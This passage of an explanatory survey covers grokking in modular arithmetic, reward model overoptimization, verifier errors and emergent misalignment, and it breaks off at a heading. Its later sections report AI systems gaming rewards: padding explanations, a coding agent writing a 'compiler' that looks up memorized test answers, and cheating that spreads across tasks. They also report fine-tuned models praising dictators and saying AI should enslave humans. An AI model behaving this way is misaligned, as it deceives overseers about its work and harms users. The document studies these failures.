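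   - cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C

The second step multiplies a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. A linear layer cannot do this, but attention can, because it multiplies values by attention weights and both depend on the input. The third step is linear, since cos C and sin C are fixed numbers for each candidate.

Adding P to a + b turns the angle through k full circles, which leaves the cosine unchanged. The score is therefore highest when c is the right remainder, without the network having to calculate the remainder in a separate step.

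For 3 + 4 modulo 5 with k = 1, each unit is 72 degrees. The inputs are at 216 and 288 degrees, which add up to 504, or 144 after a full turn. These are the scores:

| Candidate c | Angle for 7 − c | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 144° | −0.809 |
| 1 | 72° | 0.309 |
| 2 | 0° | 1 |
| 3 | 288° | 0.309 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.809 |

### Why one frequency is not enough

With five candidates, the right answer leads by 0.691. With 113, the candidates are much closer together on the circle. At k = 1, the neighbours of the right answer score cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985, so the lead is only about 0.0015. To give the right answer a probability near 1, the network would have to multiply its scores by thousands, which takes large weights.

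Because 113 is prime, every frequency puts the same 113 points on the circle, but in a different order. Changing the frequency therefore does not help by itself, but it does change which wrong answers score close to the correct one. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at k = 14 and −0.990 at k = 35, so adding the two scores eliminates it.

The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer, off by 16, would score about 2.6. That lead of about 2.4 would be more than 1,500 times as large as the lead from a single frequency.

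McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proved in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that a number of random frequencies proportional to log P is enough to give the correct answer a good lead over every wrong answer. For P = 113, their bound implies that four random frequencies give at least an even chance of a lead above 0.4. Networks that use a single frequency exist, but McCracken and colleagues rarely found them.

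### Evidence from the trained network

Nanda and colleagues found the frequencies by taking Fourier transforms of the weights, which express the weights as sums of waves. Only six frequencies were strong in the embedding table, and later parts of the network used five of them. A weighted sum of the five predicted cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 each responded almost entirely to a single frequency.

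The ablations are stronger evidence than a good fit, which could miss something the network needs. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss substantially. Removing everything except those frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so what was removed was mostly noise. When the team edited the neurons' output to remove the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines at the five frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from random guessing.

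Four more networks, trained with different random seeds, used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, and the frequencies varied from seed to seed.

### Progress before the jump

The team then used two new measures to study earlier stages of training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies are kept in the scores, so it falls as the general algorithm develops. Excluded loss is the training loss after those frequencies are removed, which shows how well the network could still do by memorization alone.

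| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops sharply |

In the middle phase, the network relies less and less on memorized answers to the training pairs, but training and test loss barely change. On new pairs, the remaining memorization still outweighs the right answer. The sudden jump comes at the end of this gradual process, when weight decay removes the remaining memorization and test loss drops.

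These measures explain a past training run better than they predict a future one. The team could identify the network's key frequencies only after it was trained, and could not tell from the curves when the jump would come. *Beyond Progress Measures* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that such measures work because they indirectly track how evenly the network spaces its embeddings. The paper instead uses the average distance between the embeddings of consecutive numbers, which closely follows the test loss. This distance is easier to compute, but it does not identify the calculation that the network performs.

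### Why the network switches

A network with perfect training accuracy can still lower its loss by raising the scores of the right answers. This usually takes larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) calls a circuit efficient if it produces large scores with a small weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). The penalty grows with the square of the norm, so if memorization needs twice the norm of the general algorithm to produce the same scores, its penalty is four times as large.

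Varma and colleagues argue that grokking requires a general solution that is more efficient than memorization but slower to learn. The network therefore memorizes first. As the general circuit develops, training can lower the total loss by strengthening it and weakening the memorized one. They built a small simulation with these properties, and it grokked. When they made the general solution less efficient, the simulation never generalized, and when both solutions were equally quick to learn, it generalized without delay.

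The amount of data determines which solution is more efficient. Memorizing another example takes more weight, while the general algorithm already handles it. Below some critical dataset size, memorization should therefore be the cheaper option. Varma and colleagues tested four predictions on addition modulo 113:

- **Efficiency.** Networks that memorized random labels needed a larger norm for the same scores as the dataset grew. Networks that used the general algorithm did not.
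- **Ungrokking.** A network that had generalized lost the ability when training continued on a small enough subset of the same data. Test accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero over a narrow range of subset sizes.
- **No effect of weight decay strength.** The strength of weight decay affects both circuits alike, so it should not change the critical size. The ungrokking curves for different strengths almost coincided.
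- **Semi-grokking.** Near the critical size, some networks should settle on a mixture. In at least 6 of 200 runs, test accuracy rose late and ended at a middling level, such as 83%.

Ungrokking is the most persuasive of these results, because the theory predicted it before anyone had reported it and few people would expect a network to forget a rule just because it is trained on fewer examples. The effect also appeared on other tasks. Semi-grokking is weaker evidence because the theory allowed it but did not require it, and Varma and colleagues suspect that many of the semi-grokked networks would have generalized fully with more training.

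The theory does not explain why the general circuit is slower to learn. It also depends on weight decay, but the network that Power and colleagues trained on division grokked without any. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may mildly favour efficient solutions, which would fit the much longer delay before that network grokked. Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked only with regularization, which could be either weight decay or dropout, a method that randomly switches off neurons during training.

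### Clock and pizza

A slightly different network can solve the same task in another way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention fixed at equal weights. The networks with ordinary attention used Nanda's algorithm, which they call the clock. The networks with fixed attention could not use attention to multiply, and learned a procedure they call the pizza.

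The pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle. The midpoint is

cos(w_k(a−b)/2) × (cos(w_k(a+b)/2), sin(w_k(a+b)/2))

It lies on a line through the centre, and the sum a + b determines which line. The first factor can be negative, which puts the midpoint on the opposite side of the centre, so the network has to treat both sides alike. It needs only absolute values for this, and ReLU neurons compute those easily. The scores are

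|cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| × cos(w_k(a+b−c))

Unlike the clock's scores, the pizza's scores depend on how far apart a and b are. At k = 1, the sums 1 + 1, 3 + 4 and 0 + 2 all equal 2 modulo 5, but the right answer scores 1 for the first, 0.809 for the second and 0.309 for the third. Inputs on nearly opposite sides of the circle are hard to classify because their midpoint is near the centre. Using several frequencies helps, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle may be close on another. The pizza network's accuracy was 32.8% when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle and 91.4% when they kept three.

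For each of three circles, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in this network's scores, while the clock formula explained 75%. Zhong and colleagues also found networks that used both algorithms at once and others that used neither. So even for this simple task, an explanation of one trained network does not apply to every network that gives the same answers.

McCracken and colleagues see the two as versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. In both, each neuron responds to a set of possible answers that are close together on its circle, and the network finds the answer common to the active neurons' sets. The similarity is real, but the two formulas make different errors, so predicting a network's mistakes requires knowing which one it uses.

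The training method can also change the circuit without changing the algorithm. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) found that every tested training method that led to grokking produced the clock's Fourier computation. But the effective number of neurons in the circuit ranged from about 154 to 254 out of 256. Networks that spread the computation over more neurons were more robust when the team deleted some. The more concentrated networks later learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using neurons that had been nearly idle.

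### Why training finds waves

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines why gradient descent finds the sines and cosines that solve the task, using two-layer networks without attention. At the start, each neuron's random weights are a mixture of all the frequencies. He and colleagues proved for a simplified network with small initial weights that the frequencies grow separately and compete within each neuron. A frequency grows faster if it starts larger and if its waves in the input and output weights are better aligned. Growth speeds up as a frequency gets larger, so one frequency soon dominates the neuron.

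They also calculated the combined output of many such neurons. For 3 + 4 modulo 23, an idealized network gives the right answer, 7, a score proportional to 10.5. On the same scale, 6 and 8 (double the two inputs) score 4.75, and every other number scores −1. The errors of individual neurons mostly cancel out, and 6 and 8 score too low to change the network's answer.

This analysis starts by describing the weights as waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead derives the waves from the training data. If you fix a, the table of answers is the list of values of b shifted by a places. Early in training, the main part of the gradient depends on these shifts. Shifting a wave changes its phase but not its frequency, so the gradient strengthens each frequency without mixing it with others. Weight decay then shrinks neurons towards zero if no frequency in them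 grows fast enough. The derivation covers only small initial weights and the leading terms of the gradient, but someone could have used it to predict the waves without having seen a trained network.

### How long the delay lasts

With learning rate η and weight decay λ, each step shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ, apart from the effect of the gradient. If the network has to shrink from a large memorizing solution to a smaller general one, the wait should be roughly proportional to

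ln(|θ_mem|² / |θ_post|²) / (ηλ)

where |θ_mem| and |θ_post| are the weight norms after memorizing and after grokking. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, derived this law and tested it in 293 training runs. Halving the weight decay should double the delay, and the inverse relation explained 97% of the variation when they changed only that setting. The norms matter less because of the logarithm. Across the range of ratios they report for the squared norms, from 7.5 to 28.5, the predicted delay increases by only two-thirds. Their method for predicting the delay once a network has memorized its data was off by 35% on average.

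The law fits these runs well but leaves out a lot. It predicts an infinite delay without weight decay, but the delay in the division run was finite. It has no separate term for the amount of data, although a small reduction can make the delay much longer. The proof also assumes that the network behaves almost linearly after memorizing, and the test networks were much narrower than the formal condition requires. He and colleagues report a grokking run in which test loss fell sharply while the weight norm was still growing, so shrinking weights cannot fully explain grokking in every set-up.

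### Multiplication

Networks also grok multiplication, but earlier researchers found that these networks seemed to use every frequency, with no clear pattern. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, showed that they had put the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo a prime, every nonzero number is a power of some fixed number. Modulo 5, the powers of 2 are

2⁰ = 1, 2¹ = 2, 2² = 4, 2³ = 3

To multiply 3 by 4 modulo 5, you can write them as powers of 2 (3 is 2³ and 4 is 2²) and add the exponents. The sum is 5, which is 1 modulo 4, so the answer is 2¹ = 2. In the same way, multiplication of nonzero numbers modulo a prime P is addition modulo P − 1, with each number replaced by its exponent.

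Nguyen trained a network with Nanda's settings to multiply modulo 113 and sorted the numbers by their exponents. Four frequencies stood out, and 496 of the 512 neurons each responded mainly to a single frequency, whereas none did when the numbers were in their usual order. About 80% of random seeds gave the same kind of solution.

Power and colleagues had pointed out in 2022 that a network that receives numbers as arbitrary symbols cannot distinguish the two tasks if zero is left out. The solution matches this argument, but researchers using standard tools had missed it. Researchers usually know much less about the structure of a language model's tasks, so failing to see a pattern in a language model is only weak evidence that no simple algorithm exists.

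### Grokking and large language models

Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok* (2022), Liu, Michaud and Tegmark induced it on tasks with images, language and molecules. According to Varma and colleagues, this required unusually large initial weights. Gu and colleagues produced it in the image classifier ResNet-18 with a dataset designed for the purpose, and noted that most earlier reports involved small networks. None of these experiments trained a large language model, so they don't show that grokking is part of how such models normally learn.

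Other experiments by Nanda and colleagues suggest that grokking is more likely when a network trains repeatedly on a small dataset. They trained a small transformer to continue repeated sequences, the task that induction heads solve. With new sequences at every step, the transformer improved abruptly, but training and test loss fell together. It grokked when they trained it repeatedly on the same 512 examples. They found the same pattern with five-digit addition. Pretraining on a huge body of text is usually more like the first case, since most passages appear only once or a few times, while fine-tuning for many epochs on a small dataset is more like the second.

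Varma and colleagues expect efficiency and learning speed to matter in large models too, but they don't expect one sharp jump. Language modelling involves many circuits, for skills such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and each may develop at its own pace. An individual skill could still grok without visibly changing the average loss. In the addition experiment with fresh data, the network learned the digits of the answer at different times, and these abrupt changes appeared only as small bumps in the overall loss curve. To detect grokking in a language model, researchers would have to measure each skill separately, on both training examples and comparable new ones.

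## Reward model overoptimization

A model can also learn to exploit flaws in its reward gradually, without the sudden change that worried Nanda and colleagues. In reward model overoptimization, the quality of the model's outputs improves at first, then falls, while the reward model's score keeps rising. This is a case of Goodhart's law, an adage that grew out of a 1975 paper on monetary policy by Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

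Researchers had often seen this happen but had not measured it carefully, because human judgments are expensive. Plotting a curve requires judgments at many stages of optimization, and each point takes many comparisons because the differences between stages are small. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They wanted to predict how far developers can safely optimize against a learned model, and hoped that measurements would help theorists who study dangerous misalignment.

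### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion weights from an earlier OpenAI project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, marking the higher-scoring reply in each pair as the preferred one. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion weights on 90% of these labels, then optimized a language model against each proxy and recorded the gold score throughout.

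"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" tests two ways of optimizing against a proxy reward model. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n replies and the one with the highest proxy score is kept, so no weights change. The other method is reinforcement learning, as in ordinary RLHF.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the reply that a small proxy scored highest was "A sponge". With n = 100, it was a reply about a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. With n = 30,000, the top reply was a definition of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the sponge. Results on single prompts are erratic, so the laws describe averages over many prompts. The pothole's score also shows that the gold model is an imperfect measure of quality.

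### Two laws and their peaks

To measure the amount of optimization, the team used the KL divergence between the optimized model and the starting model. This is the average, over the optimized model's replies, of

log(new probability of the reply / old probability of the reply)

Logarithms here are natural, so the divergence is measured in nats. If every reply the model now gives is 100 times as likely as before, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

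For best-of-n, you can work out the divergence from n alone. Rank all possible replies from 0 (lowest proxy score) to 1 (highest). An ordinary reply is equally likely to have any rank u, while the best of n has a rank with density nu^(n−1). The average of log(nu^(n−1)) over that density is

KL = log n − (n−1)/n

This is exact if no two replies tie, and an upper bound otherwise.

A small change to a model increases the KL divergence by roughly the square of its size, so Gao and colleagues used the square root, d = √KL, as their measure of distance. They set the average gold reward of the starting model to zero and found that the gold reward R followed these formulas:

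- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and between proxies. Broadly, α sets how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how quickly the gains run out.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). At twice that distance, the gain is back to zero. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). The expression in brackets equals β at that point, so the height is βd.

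If best-of-n had α = 0.9 and β = 0.2 (invented values), the peak would be at d = 2.25, where the KL divergence is 5.06 nats, which corresponds to about 430 samples.

| Samples, n | KL (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 0.99 |
| 430 | 5.07 | 2.25 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.01 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.85 |

The decline is slow because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Going from 430 samples to 60,000, which is 140 times as many, loses about 16% of the gain. Losing all of it would take about 1.7 billion samples per prompt.

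Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. It then accurately predicted the results of a new experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, which is much stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they already had. They did not test the reinforcement learning formula this way, and it cannot hold near the start of optimization, where its slope is infinite. They kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted worse, extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

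KL divergence is not a fair basis for comparing best-of-n sampling with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needs far more of it to produce the same gain, partly because changes to the model that are unrelated to the reward also add to the divergence. The two methods look much more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score, though reinforcement learning reaches a higher peak gold score.

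### Larger reward models, more data and the KL penalty

As the proxy grew, the constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of its number of weights. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every proxy size, and only β fell as the proxy grew. A small fall in β can move the peak far. For example, with α = 1, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the peak from about 20 nats to about 41 and raises its height from 1.8 to 2.2.

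More training data for the proxy also helped, but the pattern was less clean. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, but going through the same data four times did not improve it.

Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion weights and found that optimizing the larger one did not expose the proxy's flaws noticeably sooner. Gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence for both models, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. The larger model gained less from optimization because it started from a better position. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

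In these experiments, the KL penalty that developers usually add during reinforcement learning acted like early stopping. The model settled at a smaller divergence, but its gold score was no better than that of an unpenalized model at the same divergence. The team warned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings.

### Why noise alone cannot cause the decline

The simplest explanation of Goodhart's law is that the proxy equals the gold reward plus random noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then also selects for lucky noise. If the gold reward X and the noise Z are independent, normally distributed and average zero, the expected gold reward at a proxy score of s is

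s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the gold reward and the proxy's error have equal variances, a reply with a proxy score of 2 has an average gold reward of 1, and a reply with a score of 4 has an average gold reward of 2. This effect, called regressional Goodhart, means the proxy score overestimates the gold reward. But the expected gold reward still rises whenever the proxy score does, so the effect cannot produce a peak followed by a decline.

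As optimization continues, another effect must come in, and Gao and colleagues think it is mainly extremal Goodhart, in which optimization reaches replies unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy learns to reward length, and the language model keeps adding text after it stops helping. On this reading, β mostly measures how badly the proxy handles unfamiliar replies. That fits the finding that β is smaller for larger proxies, but the team did not test it separately.

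The effect of overoptimization also depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the errors are independent of true quality and very large errors are rare enough, weakening the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit, provided that quality itself has no upper bound. With heavy-tailed errors, where huge values are less rare, a model can get an enormous proxy reward with almost no gain in quality and almost no divergence from the original model. Suppose one in a million of the original model's replies gets a mistaken score of 1,000. A model trained to give such replies 1% of the time raises its average score by about 10 but diverges by only about 0.08 nats, so the KL penalty barely restrains it.

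Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed, so such extreme cases may be uncommon in current RLHF. However, the researchers' more reassuring theorem assumes that errors are independent of quality, and they doubt that this is true of real errors.

### Training without a reward model

Direct alignment algorithms skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. Since there is no separate reward model to exploit, it is not obvious that overoptimization should still occur.

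*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports that overoptimization also occurs in algorithms that train on preference data without a separate reward model. The researchers used three such algorithms to train models of 1 billion to 6.9 billion weights to summarize Reddit posts. As the gold standard, they used GPT-4's judgments of whether the models' summaries were better than ones written by people. As the models diverged further from their starting point, their win rate rose and then fell. Many runs with only a loose constraint on this divergence did best after a quarter of their first pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under one of the algorithms.

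Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about equally well. Win rates therefore rise and then fall under direct alignment too, but the results do not show which of these two formulas fits better.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to replies that nobody compared. Suppose the starting model gives replies A and B the same probability, and the data contain one vote for each. DPO's loss is lowest when A and B stay equally likely, but it does not depend on how likely they are. The loss is the same whether the model gives each 49% or gives each 1% and leaves 98% for a reply C that no one has judged. In a toy task with a single comparison, all three algorithms moved probability to sequences that were absent from the data.

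### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues had no formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simple model of the problem. Each possible reply has a gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. Given M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they proved that the average gain over the starting model is at most

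σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Each term in the minimum is a separate limit. A divergence of K allows about as much selection as choosing the best of e^K replies, and the best of n normal draws is about σ√(2 log n) above average. The number of comparisons sets the other limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other reply, so the model cannot do better than pick the best of those 2pM.

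Once K reaches about log(pM), further optimization cannot raise this ceiling and may exploit the proxy's errors. Ten times as many comparisons raise log(pM) by log 10, so the upper bound allows about 2.3 more nats, or about ten times as many samples in best-of-n sampling. Aouad and colleagues also constructed a dataset and a proxy that achieve a similar gain by comparing every pair among about √(2M) replies. That construction guarantees only half as many extra nats, although for large budgets the two bounds on the gain differ by a factor of at most about √2.

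Their experiment used a gold reward model with 70 billion weights and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 replies each. For each proxy, they found the n with the highest average gold reward. Across ten proxies of the smallest size, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

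A straight line in log M explained 99.0% of the variance, so results from the smallest proxies do not distinguish it from the predicted curve. This is unsurprising, because √(log M) rises by only 40% across the data's range. When the labels had no noise, statistical tests on the larger proxies favoured the predicted curve. The trend also held when the team added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, though the fit was looser.

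The result is good evidence that the benefit of extra comparisons shrinks quickly. It is weaker evidence for the exact rule of 2.3 nats, because the main test measures how high the gold reward peaks rather than where it peaks. Each increase in data also added new prompts, so the experiment does not separate the effect of having more comparisons from the effect of having more varied ones. The theorem gives an upper bound that levels off, so it does not predict how steeply the gold reward falls after the peak.

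### Ensembles and pessimism

If reward models make different mistakes, a reply that fools one of them may not fool the rest. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways. Suppose four models correctly give a bad reply 0 and the fifth gives it 10:

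- The mean is 2, so the mistake still earns a reward.
- The minimum is 0.
- The mean minus half the variance is 2 − 8 = −6, so disagreement itself lowers the score.

"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" repeated Gao's set-up with open models and reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. Under best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, averaging the reward models' scores still led to overoptimization, but the two cautious rules for combining them did not. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimization. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward.

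The members of these ensembles shared one pretrained model, which may also give them the same errors. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five models from scratch and fine-tuned each five times on human preferences. All 25 reward models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data, but two from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 replies was best. Ensembles that combined different pretraining runs were more robust than those that varied only the fine-tuning.

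Even ensembles of reward models did not solve overoptimization. Language models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic layouts. All the reward models in an ensemble gave high scores to outputs with these flaws, so there was little disagreement to penalize.

Another approach is to change how the system chooses a reply. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved that best-of-n can get worse once n is large enough, and designed an alternative that does not. Their pessimistic method limits how much more likely a high-scoring reply can become, because high scores on rare replies are the least trustworthy. They tested it on school mathematics problems, where the gold standard is whether the answer is right. Accuracy under best-of-n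 rose and then fell, while accuracy under the pessimistic method levelled off. They also proved a limit on how well any such method can do with an inaccurate reward model, so pessimism can prevent the decline but cannot supply information that the reward model lacks about which replies are good.

### Human judges and better AI judges

None of these laws comes from a long series of human judgments. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their gold model does not capture the difference between what human labels reward and what people want, for instance when a reply only looks good. Their proxies might also share errors with the gold model. Later studies also use models in place of human judges. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) calls human evaluation too expensive and too slow for tracking a training run, and uses GPT-4o instead. *Reward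 Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies repeated rounds of feedback, with preferences supplied by a 7-billion-parameter reward model.

Gao's results gave weak evidence that a proxy with a lower test loss is more robust to optimization. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found a case in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* where test accuracy was a poor guide to how well a reward model worked in training. They trained language models to judge stories, either by reasoning first or by answering immediately. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a gold judge on a fixed set of stories, but when the judges' rewards were used to train a writer, the immediate judges produced the better writer in seven of eight matched comparisons. With one reasoning judge, the writer's gold rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the end of the main run.

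The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause of their different results. The gold judge answered without reasoning first, which might favour judges that do the same. Even so, accuracy on a fixed test set did not show which judge would stay reliable once the writer started adapting to it.

A more accurate judge can still reduce overoptimization. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions, using an AI judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. They used three stronger models as a reference. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three reference models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained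 with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge kept improving.

Using the strong judge did not fix the flaws in the list of criteria. Judges using the criteria preferred the trained model, but judges rating overall quality without them preferred the original. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

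### Tasks with checkable rewards

In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer. This removes the reward model's errors, but the checker can still accept wrong answers. Suppose a model cannot solve a programming problem, and each wrong attempt has a 2% chance of passing the tests. After 100 attempts, the chance that at least one has passed is 87%. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) modelled the trade-off between the benefit of accepting a right program and the harm of accepting a wrong one, and found that the expected benefit peaks after very few attempts. If the harm is ten times the benefit, the best number of attempts is zero.

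Training against a faulty checker can have the same effect. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) distinguishes the share of answers that a checker accepts, p, from the share of those accepted answers that are wrong, q. The share of all answers that are both accepted and correct is p(1 − q), which can fall while p rises. Correctness declined throughout the recorded training when q started at 0.5, but acceptance and correctness both kept rising when q started at 0.1. Training against the same kind of checker can therefore help or harm depending on how many of the accepted answers are wrong at the start.

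*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features. Almost every agent passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden scores at the 90th percentile of runs grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, and further search did not reliably close it. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorized answers to the tests.

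Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but that label is too broad because the hidden tests are harder. A program with bugs in how its parts interact would also show a gap, even if it wasn't written to game the tests. Program size explained only 21% of the variation, so the trend is too loose to be a law like Gao's.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) removed the doubt about the gold standard by using a task with an exact one. A set of rules allows or blocks an action based on ten properties, such as the user's role and the tool involved. A language model has to explain each decision by naming the properties that caused it. There are only 124,416 possible cases, so a program can work out exactly which properties mattered.

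The team then trained the model on deliberately faulty rewards. One gave full credit for naming enough properties to settle the decision and did not penalize irrelevant extras. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case naming eight properties when three were enough. The faulty reward reached 0.940, while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward raised the true reward to an average of 0.871.

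Other faults had different effects. A reward that checked only the decision soon gave every reply full marks, so the model learned nothing in 137 of 150 training steps. A reward that could not distinguish between closely related properties did no harm. Arunkumar and colleagues could largely predict the type of outcome in advance from how often a reward scored the worse of two explanations higher, whether it tended to score too high, and how often it gave every reply the same mark in a short trial. They predicted the amount of damage less reliably. The reward that ignored padding lowered true quality in all 10 replication runs, clearly in seven, but the size of the loss did not replicate.

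Exploits learned on one task can spread to others. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that had learned to cheat on a number puzzle also cheated on separate programming problems, though less often on harder ones. Learning to cheat can also lead to harmful behaviour unrelated to the reward, a form of emergent misalignment.

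## Emergent misalignment: narrow training, broad change

Learning a narrow habit, such as cheating, can make a language model harmful on unrelated topics. Betley, Tan and colleagues first saw this effect, called emergent misalignment, after fine-tuning a model to write insecure code. Li, Dai and colleagues note in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) that the discovery was accidental. Betley, Tan and colleagues described it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and *Nature* published a later version in January 2026.

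### The insecure code and its control

The fine-tuning data consisted of 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them. After fine-tuning, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as it had been trained to do, according to Nature Asia. But when Betley and colleagues asked it about topics unrelated to programming, it sometimes praised dictators, recommended crimes or said that AI should enslave humans. They also found the effect in other models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, Nature Asia reports.

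Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. On eight selected questions, 20% of the answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. On 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance, 6% were misaligned, as Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*.

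Betley and colleagues also made two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure answers. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that users asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a computer security course. Neither dataset caused broad misalignment, so the insecure code does not explain the effect on its own. The request changes what the answer implies about the assistant, since giving a teacher a flawed example is helpful, unlike slipping the same flaw into someone's program.

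Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that training on the educational control dataset can still make GPT-4.1 misaligned, but mostly on prompts that resemble the training data. The trained model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When they added wording about preparing materials for a class, similar to the training requests, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without this wording, and GPT-4o trained on the educational data reached only 0.3%.

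### Competing explanations

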